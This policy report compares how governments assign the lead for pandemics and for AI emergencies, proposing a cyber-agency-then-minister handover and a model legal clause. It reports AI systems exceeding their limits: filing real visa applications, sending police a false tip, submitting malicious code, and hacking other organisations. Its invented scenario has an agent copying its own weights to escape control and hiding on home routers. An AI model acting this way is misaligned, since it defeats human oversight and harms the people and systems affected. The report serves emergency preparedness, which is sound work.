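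That December, Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House. Its director was to be the president's main adviser on pandemics and to coordinate federal agencies' work. This was sensible because both Trump and Biden had ended up running the COVID-19 response from the White House, with staff they had to gather during the emergency. A permanent staff would already know the agencies and their plans. Paul Friedrichs, a retired general and military doctor, became the office's first director in August 2023, and the office later coordinated the federal response to bird flu in dairy cattle.

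Neither arrangement survived the change of president intact. Trump had said during the 2024 campaign that he would probably disband the White House office. He did not need to ask Congress to repeal the law, and the office kept its legal duties, but by the spring of 2025 it had almost no staff. Gerald Parker, a former health official who was handling biosecurity from the National Security Council, left in July.

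In March 2025 HHS also announced that ASPR would move into the CDC as part of a large departmental reorganisation. One argument for the move was that a single head could settle disputes like the one the two agencies had in early 2020 over who was in charge of evacuated Americans. But the law makes the assistant secretary who runs ASPR the health secretary's principal adviser on emergency preparedness and response, and that job would be awkward for someone who reports to the CDC's director. The move would also undo most of ASPR's 2022 promotion. ASPR was still operating under its own name in late 2025.

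FEMA also lost more than 2,000 staff in the first half of 2025, and Trump appointed a council to consider its future. So HHS would have less help to call on than in 2020, whichever agency was formally in charge.

### The auditors' warning

GAO, Congress's auditor, had already concluded that the problem went beyond one president. In January 2022 it added HHS's leadership and coordination of public health emergencies to its high-risk list, a register of government activities that need major reform or are especially open to waste and failure. It described weaknesses in five areas, which it had been finding for more than a decade:

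- setting clear roles and responsibilities for federal, state, local and other partners
- collecting and analysing complete and consistent data
- communicating clearly with partners and the public
- being transparent and accountable, to protect programmes and build trust
- understanding what its partners can and can't do

At that point GAO had made 115 recommendations on the subject since 2007, and 72 were still open. That is a poor record, though in such a tally a missing form counts the same as a missing national plan. GAO updates the full list at the start of each Congress, and HHS's leadership of health emergencies was still on it in February 2025. To come off the list, an agency has to show commitment from its leaders, enough capacity, a plan, a way to monitor the plan, and progress.

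The first area GAO lists caused most of the trouble between HHS and FEMA. But GAO assumes that HHS will lead and asks it to do the job better. It doesn't settle whether a health department could lead a response that includes closing schools and airports. Even if HHS carried out every open recommendation, the White House could still take over the lead in the second month of a pandemic.

### Japan and Australia

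Japan made a bigger change than Britain by having the named lead's staff work for the prime minister. During COVID-19 the government had divided the work among the health minister, a minister for economic revitalisation and, later, a minister for vaccines. Officials from different ministries had to agree on most things. On 1 September 2023 Japan opened the Cabinet Agency for Infectious Disease Crisis Management, which serves the prime minister and the chief cabinet secretary. A deputy chief cabinet secretary, one of the most senior officials in the government, runs it.

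The agency is a planning office with 38 staff in ordinary times. In an emergency it can become a headquarters with 101 staff, or about 300 counting officials who keep a post in another ministry. The health ministry still does most of the technical work. In April 2025 the government merged its infectious disease institute with a large research hospital to provide scientific advice.

Japanese law already made the prime minister head of the government's pandemic headquarters. An amendment in 2023 let the prime minister give instructions to ministries and prefectural governors earlier in an outbreak. The legal authority, the supporting office and the plan therefore all centre on the prime minister. Of the four reforms, this one comes closest to matching the named lead with the probable one. But the agency has not yet faced a large pandemic, and its 38 staff may find it hard to get the attention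 of big ministries when there is no emergency.

Australia mostly kept its existing lead and set up a new agency to improve the advice governments receive. It had been one of the few rich countries without a national disease control agency. The federal government opened an interim one inside its health department in January 2024, and the Australian Centre for Disease Control became an independent statutory agency on 1 January 2026. Its job is to collect consistent data from the states and give governments expert advice, much of which it is expected to publish.

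The centre can't close a school or a state border, because those powers stay with the states. The prime minister and state leaders would still have to agree on policy. This may be the right choice in a federation where no national body could take over the states' work. South Korea made a similar choice in 2020, when it made its disease agency independent but didn't give it the lead over the whole government. Better data may reduce future disagreements between Australia's leaders about internal borders, but it won't end them.

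### If a pandemic began now

| Country | Named lead | Likely actual lead | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | DHSC at first, then the Cabinet Office in a whole-system emergency | The same, with the prime minister deciding strategy | When the change would happen |
| United States | HHS for health and medical matters; the president overall | The White House, with an agency the president picks at the time | Who in the White House would do the work |
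| Japan | The prime minister, supported by the new agency | The same | Whether a small agency could expand fast enough |
| Australia | The federal health department for national health coordination; the states for their own responses | The prime minister and state leaders together | Whether they could agree on borders |

In Britain, the lead named in the plan would probably be running the response after the first month or two, because the plan now roughly matches the structure that the government eventually found to work in 2020. Who would lead in the first few weeks is less certain, because UK government policy leaves the move to a central response "at the discretion of the Prime Minister". Some discretion is unavoidable, since no rule can foresee every emergency, but a prime minister who doubts the threat could wait as Johnson did. If there were a published threshold, the prime minister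 would at least have to explain the delay.

The United States has the widest gap. The president could legally give the lead to HHS, FEMA, the vice president or a new task force, as in 2020. Congress tried to narrow the choice by creating a White House office meant to be useful to any president, but it couldn't make a president staff the office or listen to it.

Britain's arrangements are even easier to undo, because the Amber Book is guidance and a new prime minister could replace it without a vote. Its advantage over the American office is that thousands of officials also use it for floods, cyber attacks and storms, and would notice if it disappeared. Few people depend on a pandemic-only office between outbreaks, so a later government can leave it unstaffed with little political opposition.

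Legislators who create such an office can make its neglect easier to see. Congress could have required the White House to report every three months how many people worked there, who was in charge and when the director had last briefed the president. Senators would then have seen that the office was empty in the first quarter of 2025, without waiting for an outbreak, although the reports would not have kept Friedrichs's team in place.

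## Who is named to lead in an AI emergency today

Most governments have revised their pandemic plans, but few have decided who would lead in an AI capability emergency. Such an emergency arises when a sudden advance in AI capabilities, or the behaviour of an advanced system, demands urgent government action. For example, a model might find security flaws in bank and hospital systems faster than engineers can fix them, or escape its developer's control. By early December 2026, neither the American nor the British government had publicly named a lead for such an emergency. Both had set up new AI bodies close to the head of government, but mainly to make policy.

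### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force, tasked with "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country ahead in the technology (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

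Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

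The Force's legal basis looks weak. Trump created it in a social media post, and Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* mentions no statute or executive order behind it. It has since adopted a charter, but a charter can't grant powers that Congress has not, so each member has only the powers of their own office. Ferguson's commission can take a company to court for deceiving its customers, and Clayton can set priorities for the intelligence agencies, but neither has a general power to order a developer to switch off a model. Like the Coronavirus Task Force of January 2020, the Force is a committee of people who run other organisations and can't command one another.

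Other agencies already had parts of the job. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave roles to the Treasury and several other agencies. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department manages voluntary government reviews of new models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all used. Curi describes the Force as a way to bring this scattered work together, but reports that its members disagree. Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while Michael is wary of anything that might slow the companies down. Kupor told her that regulation might end up divided among agencies.

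The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

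The 120 days run until mid-February 2027. By then the Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine what the federal government is responsible for, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). So it is still undecided who should do what in an emergency, and the Force is one of the bodies meant to decide it.

In December it agreed its first deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). These steps may make an emergency less likely,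 but they don't settle who would run the government's response to one.

### Where a company would report an incident

The Force's work on incident reports is more directly useful in an emergency. It began with a case in which an Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

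The Force responded by telling AI companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". At the October meeting they asked Michael to design the reporting process, which is meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

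The next day three agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test advanced AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains the main definitions:

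- **A control incident** happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the limits or human oversight its operator put in place. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
- **A control near-miss** falls short of that but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas an ordinary cyber incident targets a computer system or its data. The definition therefore excludes cases caused mainly by an outsider who tricked the agent with hidden instructions. The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

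These are sensible practices, and the definitions give officials a common way to describe what has gone wrong. But the guidance has its own channels for sharing reports with NIST, the NSA and CISA, while Michael is designing a separate process for the Force. The Force's process also covers hacks and jailbreaks, but a company may not know in the first hour which kind of incident it has. States had the same trouble in the Crimson Contagion exercise when deciding whether to send requests to ASPR or the CDC. Having a single telephone number, staffed at night, would solve most of this, whichever agency answered it.

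A report can also arrive too late to help. In another of Anthropic's cases, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline would have done little to shorten the first two months of that delay, because nobody knew there was anything to report. Only better monitoring inside the company could have caught the false tip sooner.

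Companies also have a reason to keep quiet. Hoefer points out that a frank report on what failed and what engineers knew is useful to a prosecutor or to someone suing the company. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, reports that the Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If so, that is in tension with the October warning, though the two could work together if leniency applied to prompt reports and penalties to late ones.

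### Who would lead an American response

Formally, the president would lead, as in any federal response, and he could choose anyone to coordinate it. The Force is the obvious candidate because its leaders already report to him and deal with the companies. But Trump assigned it to coordinate policy and the government's dealings with companies and the public, and its published tasks do not include directing a response.

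The nearest existing rule is PPD-41, a 2016 presidential directive on cyberattacks, which divided the federal response to a major attack by task. The FBI would investigate and pursue the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security would help the victims, and an office under the director of national intelligence would coordinate intelligence. This division could work well if criminals used an AI model to attack hospitals, but it fits less well if the attacker is a model that an American company was testing. The most urgent job might then be to get the company to stop the model, and the directive did not assign that job to anyone.

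FEMA could help with the consequences of an AI emergency. The Stafford Act lets a president declare an emergency whenever he decides that states need federal help to save lives or protect property, so a long power cut caused by an AI system could qualify. But a declaration would not give FEMA authority over the system's developer or any expertise in AI.

Wiles or Clayton would likely convene the response, with several agencies carrying it out under their own laws. That may be fast, as long as the president is available and the members agree. If Bessent wanted to restrict a model and Michael did not, only Trump or someone clearly acting on his behalf could settle the disagreement.

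### The British default

The British government moved its AI work to the centre of government in July 2026, when it abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes* gives the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. A new AI Taskforce sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI. A minister who attends cabinet is also responsible for AI. The taskforce's stated purpose is to drive strategy and help the country benefit from AI, so its role is very different from that of the taskforce that would take over from COBR in a long crisis.

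Britain's list of lead departments is meant to settle who leads in an emergency. It covers 46 types of emergency, and AI isn't one of them. The list dates from August 2023. The web page that carries it, the Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), was updated on 26 November 2026, but only to remove a separate guide to the lead department's role.

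The closest entries cover disruption to critical sectors, including from cyberattacks and major software failures, and name a lead for each sector. If an AI system disrupted banks, electricity and hospitals in England on the same day, the Treasury would lead on the banks, the energy department on the electricity and DHSC on the hospitals. DSIT is still listed as the lead for telecommunications, more than four months after the government announced its abolition. Telecoms policy has moved to the culture department, so officials can work out the new lead, but they shouldn't have to do so during an outage.

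The UK Government leaves a few types of risk off its published list of leads on national security grounds, so AI may have a lead that the public can't see. An undisclosed lead would be enough for ministers, but AI companies, councils and hospitals also need to know whom to call.

With no department named, the Cabinet Office would lead by default. This is a better starting point than the US one, because the AI testers, the AI policy staff and the people who run COBR now work in or beside the same department.

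The drawback is that the Cabinet Office is also responsible for getting the civil service to use more AI. If an emergency called for switching off a system that thousands of officials relied on, the department would have to judge its own programme. The AI Security Institute could also be involved in what caused the emergency. To its credit, the institute itself reported in October that a Claude model it was testing had submitted malicious code to a real software project. If something like that happens on a larger scale, a minister from outside the Cabinet Office should chair the meetings.

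Ministers could act under the Civil Contingencies Act, which covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare by disrupting money, energy, communications and other essentials. Emergency regulations under the Act can ban specified activities, though they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days in any case. The regulations would be of limited use against a model running in a data centre abroad, where ministers would need the company's cooperation or another government's help.

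### China, Australia and California

China has gone further by listing AI security incidents among the emergencies officials must prepare for under its February 2025 national emergency plan. For the most serious incidents of any kind, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, make the main decisions. Provincial leaders normally run the response in their areas, and ministries handle their own fields. It is less clear which ministry would manage the daily response to an AI emergency. The Cyberspace Administration seems the most likely, because it already coordinates the response to cybersecurity incidents.

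Australia's crisis framework gives each type of crisis a lead minister and a coordinating agency. Critics have pointed out that it has no clear category for AI. An AI-enabled cyberattack would probably go to the Department of Home Affairs, which coordinates the response to major cyber incidents. If someone made a pathogen with an AI model's help, the result would look like a health emergency at first, and the health department might not think to ask which model they had used.

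California may have the clearest arrangement of any government discussed here, although it designed most of it for fires and earthquakes. Its governor can proclaim a state of emergency and then direct state agencies, suspend some state rules and commandeer private property. The statute's examples of emergencies include cyberterrorism, and its wording allows for others. The state's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to that office, normally within 15 days.

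The threshold for those reports is high, since most of the categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, state officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, but the rules there don't require an independent investigation. The federal guidance is stronger than California's law on near-misses, and a lead that hears only about injuries will learn little from them.

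In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California applies SB 53 will affect AI policy well beyond the state. In November 2026 the state also had proposals before it on AI standards and emergency powers. Powers over AI developers would fill a gap, since SB 53 gives the emergency office information but doesn't let it order a company to stop a model.

### The arrangements compared

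The entries on exercises cover only those that governments have made public.

| Government | Named lead | Legal power | Staff | Exercised for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None for AI; the president by default, probably through the Super Intelligence Force | The Force has none of its own; members keep the powers of their offices | Four leaders with other full-time jobs; staff in their agencies | Not as the Force; CISA ran tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024 |
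| United Kingdom | None on the public list; the Cabinet Office by default | Ministers can make temporary emergency regulations | COBR's crisis staff and the AI Security Institute | No published exercise; COBR practised for a pandemic in 2025 |
| China | Party leadership and the State Council for the most serious incidents | Broad powers over ministries, provinces and companies | Existing ministries and provincial governments | None publicly known |
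| Australia | None clearly for AI; Home Affairs for major cyber incidents | Depends on the type of crisis; states keep their own powers | Existing federal and state agencies | None publicly known |
| California | The governor, for emergencies in general | Can direct state agencies and commandeer property in a state of emergency | Office of Emergency Services | None publicly known |

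## Writing the lead role for an AI emergency: a worked example

An American or British planner who wants to name a lead for an AI emergency has to write most of the role from scratch, though the pandemic record helps with part of it. A serious AI incident could become too big for the department that normally handles the subject, as COVID-19 did, and officials would have to act before they understood it. Someone would have to decide whose losses to accept. The work might also last a long time. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents "may become a persistent feature of the environment".

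### Where the comparison with pandemics fails

The biggest difference is speed. President Trump took seven weeks to move the operational lead from HHS to FEMA, and an AI emergency might reach the same point within a day. An incident involving AI agents "could play out quicker and wider than other major incidents", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adds that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. Nobody could lead the first response to those incidents, which would depend entirely on automatic controls that companies had installed beforehand. The lead's job would start with deciding when to switch the affected systems back on.

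Private companies also hold most of what the lead would need. Any hospital can take a sample of a virus, but the developer may be the only one with the model, its logs and the engineers who understand it. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies. The government would therefore depend on the organisation whose mistake may have caused the emergency. Britain's health department gave false reassurance about its own capacity in 2020, and a company protecting its share price has more reason to do so.

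In an AI emergency, some important facts may be secret because they are commercially valuable or would help an attacker. A rule that advisers publish their papers within a week suits a pandemic but would need exceptions for AI. A few legislators could read the withheld papers in private.

An AI emergency may also involve another state. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an insider helps a foreign power steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The American government can't take the weights back, so its remaining options are mostly diplomatic or military. During COVID-19, by contrast, governments were all trying to protect their people from the same virus, even as they blamed one another.

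Unlike a virus, a hostile AI system could also plan its return. Gruetzemacher describes one that hides pieces of itself on home devices, along with a program that watches the news for signs that officials are relaxing their controls. This scenario is speculative, but it affects when the lead should stand down. Falling cases are good evidence that an epidemic is easing, but officials might learn very little about such a system from two quiet weeks.

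The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 is a closer precedent than COVID-19 for the first day of an AI emergency. Within a day, it locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries and badly disrupted British hospitals. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) says that Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre was able to coordinate the response because people trusted its technical skill. But some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. The attack was unusually easy to end. A researcher outside government stopped it that evening by buying a web address, and Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier.

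### What researchers have proposed

"Reporting is not response," argues The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. It points out that no American federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Even the reporting rules are slow for an emergency that lasts hours. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, list the deadlines:

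- California allows 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents.
- The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. A phone call within an hour, followed by a written report the next day, would suit a fast-moving incident better. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants companies to be required to report because it considers voluntary reporting insufficient.

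Wasil and colleagues argue that the federal government "may only have days or weeks to implement an effective response", and that agencies would act faster if each knew beforehand what it was and was not expected to do. They suggest settling these roles through written plans, agreements between agencies and tabletop exercises. They also describe a junior official who receives an alarming report and doesn't know whom to tell, and a senior official who can't see why a model that speeds up AI research is a security problem. A staffed hotline would help the junior official, and briefings would help the senior one.

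In one of their scenarios, the government halts the dangerous system, secures its weights and convenes experts within 48 hours, but they don't assign those jobs to particular agencies. They would leave much of the planning to a new AI preparedness office modelled on the White House pandemic office. The pandemic office had almost no staff by the spring of 2025, so the AI office's staffing should be protected.

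Other researchers do name a body. CNAS would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, the interagency lead for AI risks. Wilkinson and colleagues would give the AI safety institutes of several countries formal duties in a crisis, since their agreements with developers give them access that other agencies lack. Both proposals would put technical knowledge close to the decisions. But an agency that advises well on AI risks may still manage an emergency poorly. CNAS would also have two White House bodies co-lead a working group on AI and national security, although Britain's pandemic board, which was co-chaired, went a year without meeting.

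In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Zhang and colleagues suggest filling this gap with the capability thresholds in developers' own safety policies. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards once a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The advantage is that engineers and officials agree on the threshold while nobody is under pressure to change it.

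Gruetzemacher instead grades incidents by how much damage the remedy would do:

- **Class 0** needs only targeted steps, up to isolating a single data centre.
- **Class 1** justifies real restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network.
- **Class 2** justifies shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which would itself be a catastrophe.

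If an AI system is working against its operators, he would have officials move up these steps deliberately, with a more senior person authorising each one. For accidents, he prefers automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when share prices collapse. He thinks circuit-breakers are generally a bad idea at Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off power to hospitals. Planners can use this scheme directly because it links the size of a decision to the seniority of the person making it.

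The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, makes the most detailed argument about legal powers. According to Gevao's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre argues that the UK government lacks the powers to intervene in a crisis and relies too heavily on companies' voluntary promises. It wants ministers to be able to demand information, direct a company's actions and restrict access to a model. Wilkinson and colleagues propose contingency powers that start automatically when an incident meets set conditions, subject to the courts and to strict transparency rules. An automatic start saves time, but whoever judges whether the conditions are met can switch on the powers, so the plan should name that person.

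CNAS wants companies to take part in drills alongside agencies, and Somani and colleagues want developers to practise their own procedures for raising an alarm. Both matter because the government's response in the first hour depends on what a company's night staff do. All these proposals are based more on analogy than on experience.

### Comparing the candidates

The table compares five kinds of body in general terms, and particular countries will differ.

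| Candidate | Legal power over others | Operational staff | Technical knowledge | Access to firms | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government's office | Few powers of its own, but ministers usually comply | Few | Little | Can reach any chief executive | Strong |
| Cyber security agency | Limited over private firms unless a law adds to it | Incident teams, often on duty overnight | Strong on networks, weaker on how models behave | Good with cloud and infrastructure firms | Moderate, through a minister |
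| AI testing institute | Usually none | Few, mostly researchers | Strongest on models | Best with developers, often by agreement | Moderate, but it may have tested the model involved |
| Defence or intelligence body | Strong over its own people, restricted at home | Many | Strong on hostile states and cyber operations | Good with contractors | Weak, because much of its work is secret |
| Emergency management agency | Can sometimes task other agencies after a disaster declaration | The most field staff | Little | Good with utilities and suppliers | Moderate |

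The AI institute knows the most about models, but making it the lead could reduce what it learns, because developers who share information by agreement may share less with a body that can shut them down. An institute of researchers would also struggle to staff a control room at night for months. It should instead be the chief technical adviser, with a scientist on call at all times.

A defence or intelligence body would be the natural choice for action against a foreign state. But if it led the whole response, it would decide in secret how much disruption hospitals and banks should bear. An emergency management agency could look after people who had lost power or water, but it could give a developer little advice on containing a model. FEMA had a similar problem in 2020, when it took over medical supplies without enough medical expertise.

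That leaves the cyber security agency and the head of government's office. The agency can start work in minutes and knows how to isolate a computer, but its director shouldn't decide whether patients go without their records. The head of government's office can make that kind of decision but can't trace a copied model through a cloud firm's servers. So the agency's director should probably lead at first, and a minister in the head of government's office should take over if the emergency grows. Changes of lead caused weeks of confusion in 2020, so the plan should allow only one change during the acute phase and specify it exactly.

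### From the first report to month six

This invented scenario is set in a country with a prime minister, a 24-hour cyber agency, an AI testing institute and a parliament that has already passed the necessary emergency powers. Parts of the scenario have precedents. In July 2026, as CNAS notes, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another organisation's systems.

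At 2.10 on a Tuesday morning, an engineer at an AI company discovers that a research agent has copied its own weights to servers at two cloud firms without being told to. She stops the agent and calls the national incident number. The cyber agency's duty officer answers and wakes the director and the AI institute's on-call scientist. The director is now the lead, and by 3.30 she has ordered the company to preserve its logs and the cloud firms to freeze 11 accounts. These are Class 0 measures, so she doesn't need a minister's approval, but she tells the prime minister's duty office what she has done.

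At 11 a.m. the cloud firms find more copies. One is on the servers of a contractor that runs appointment systems for 40 hospitals, and another is abroad. The director proposes disconnecting a whole cloud region for six hours, a Class 1 measure that would interrupt the hospitals' systems. Under the plan, both the foreign copy and the proposed interruption trigger a handover. She phones the resilience minister in the prime minister's office, who takes over at 11.20. The office sends every department and both cloud firms a written notice with the time of the handover and the minister's phone number.

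The institute's scientist thinks the copies are trying to spread but can't say how capable they are. The health department reports that the hospitals could work on paper for about a day if they had time to print their lists. The minister sets the disconnection for 1 p.m., which gives the hospitals an hour and a half to prepare but also leaves the copies online for that time. She tells the hospitals by phone and makes no public announcement until the region is offline, because the copies have internet access and could read it. Meanwhile, the foreign ministry asks the other government to seize the server on its territory, since the minister has no power there.

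On Friday the director's original orders reach their 72-hour limit. The minister renews them and tells parliament why. By the end of week three, nobody has found a new copy for ten days, and the company asks for permission to restart its research. The minister refuses to allow it until the institute has tested the restored systems.

In week four, a small taskforce replaces the daily crisis meetings, and parliament votes to extend the orders. In week seven, the institute finds pieces of the model on several thousand home routers, which the agency spends three weeks clearing. If the government had declared the emergency over in week three, it would have had to reassemble everyone.

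At 60 days the national auditor reviews the arrangement. A third of the cyber agency's incident staff are still on this case, and its ordinary work is badly behind. The auditor recommends borrowing staff from the armed forces but sees no reason to change the lead. In month six, after a clean set of tests and 90 days without an active copy, the minister returns the remaining work to the director and the emergency orders lapse. A regulator decides whether the company may restart its research, and an independent inquiry begins.

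| Time | Who leads | Who advises | What triggers the next change | What the cyber director does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nine hours | Cyber agency's director | AI institute and the company's engineers | A copy abroad, and a proposal that would interrupt hospital systems | Leads the whole response |
| Hour nine to week four | Resilience minister | Cyber director, AI institute, health department and foreign ministry | Four weeks of crisis meetings | Runs technical containment |
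| Week four to month six | Resilience minister, through a taskforce | The same bodies, with an outside review at 60 days | 90 days without an active copy, and clean tests | Runs containment with borrowed staff |
| After month six | Cyber agency's director | AI institute | A new active copy | Monitors, without emergency powers |

The company advises throughout but never leads. The director needs its engineers present because they know the model best, but she also needs the institute's scientist to check what they tell her.

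If a foreign state had stolen the model, the minister would still have led the response, but intelligence officers would have run the search abroad. If the model had helped someone make a pathogen, the health department would have led the work on patients and outbreaks while the cyber director dealt with the model.

### A model clause

The clause below would put these choices into a national plan. The plan can't create the powers in the clause's third paragraph, so parliament would first have to grant them by law. The dates suit a plan adopted in early 2027.

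> **Lead for AI emergencies**
>
> 1. **Start.** An AI emergency begins when the Director of the National Cyber Security Agency judges that an AI system's actions threaten serious harm, or that a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold without adequate safeguards.
> 2. **Lead and deputy.** The Director leads the government's response. If the Director does not answer within 15 minutes, the Deputy Director leads.
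> 3. **Powers.** The Director may order a developer or cloud provider to stop a model, suspend accounts, preserve records and supply information. Each order must be in writing and lapses after 72 hours unless the Minister for Resilience renews it, and after 30 days unless parliament does.
> 4. **Handover.** The Minister takes over if the emergency disrupts two or more essential services or involves another country, if a proposed order would interrupt an essential service, or if the Director asks. The Prime Minister may transfer the lead at any time by written notice.
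> 5. **After the handover.** The Director remains in charge of technical containment. The Minister speaks for the government, and the Home Secretary deputises for the Minister. Only the Prime Minister may order a national shutdown of networks or power.
> 6. **Review.** The national auditor reviews the lead 60 days into any emergency, and reviews this clause by 30 November 2027. The clause expires on 31 December 2028 unless parliament renews it.
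> 7. **Exercise.** The government tests the handover overnight, with at least two developers, by 30 June 2027 and every year after.

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum post, raises the question of who decides that an incident has become an emergency. The first paragraph gives that decision to one official. Relying on one person's judgement is a risk, but a committee would be slower at 2 a.m. If the official wrongly declares an emergency, she can cause at most 72 hours of disruption before a minister has to agree with her.

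Most of the triggers in the fourth paragraph concern what the response requires, because officials can usually tell within hours whether a problem has crossed a border or whether an order would interrupt a hospital's systems, but may need weeks to work out how dangerous a model is. Some of these handovers will turn out to be unnecessary, but little is lost if a minister leads for a day and then hands the work back.

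The protocol for testing a pandemic lead would work here with two changes. The exercise would need to run on a shorter timeline, and it should use the companies' real night staff and the real telephone number.

### "Leaders will override any plan"

Presidents Trump and Macron departed from their countries' pandemic plans in 2020, so a sceptic could reasonably conclude that naming a lead is pointless.

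But leaders who depart from a plan still use much of what was prepared under it. FEMA and HHS formed the joint coordination group described in the American plan, and political leaders in Taiwan and South Korea joined the planned structures. Whoever ends up in charge can use the legal powers, the list of telephone numbers and the staff who already know one another.

The objection is also weaker for an AI emergency, because much may happen before any leader can intervene. In the scenario, the director froze the accounts 80 minutes after the first call. A prime minister could have replaced her later that morning, but someone still needed the authority to act at 3.30 a.m.

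Planners can reduce the risk of an override by asking the head of government's closest staff whom they would actually call. If they wouldn't call the named lead, the plan probably names the wrong person. The model clause also lets the prime minister change the lead by written notice, so that everyone at least knows whose instructions to follow after an override. These measures don't help if the leader won't decide, and even a good clause may go unused, as happened in South Korea, which already had one when MERS arrived in 2015.

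### "An early choice gives power to the wrong body"

The next AI emergency could be a financial panic or a stolen weapon design rather than a model copying itself. A cyber agency with new powers might treat any of these as a cyber problem and be reluctant to give up the lead. The choice of lead can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that Britain's science department kept the government's register of AI risks, which included loss of control (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Five months later the government announced that it would abolish the department, so a plan that named the department's top official would have needed rewriting that week.

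This is a good argument for limiting the lead's powers and reviewing the choice often, but a weaker one for naming nobody, because someone will take charge anyway. In the first hours that would probably be the developer, which has the most knowledge and the largest conflict of interest, or whichever agency happened to respond first.

HHS is the obvious example of an agency that was named early and proved too small, but a definite rule for moving operations to FEMA would have prevented much of the confusion. A cyber agency that leads for nine hours, under orders that lapse in three days, should do limited harm even if it is the wrong choice. The danger grows if ministers keep renewing those orders out of habit, so the clause requires a vote in parliament after 30 days and has its own expiry date.
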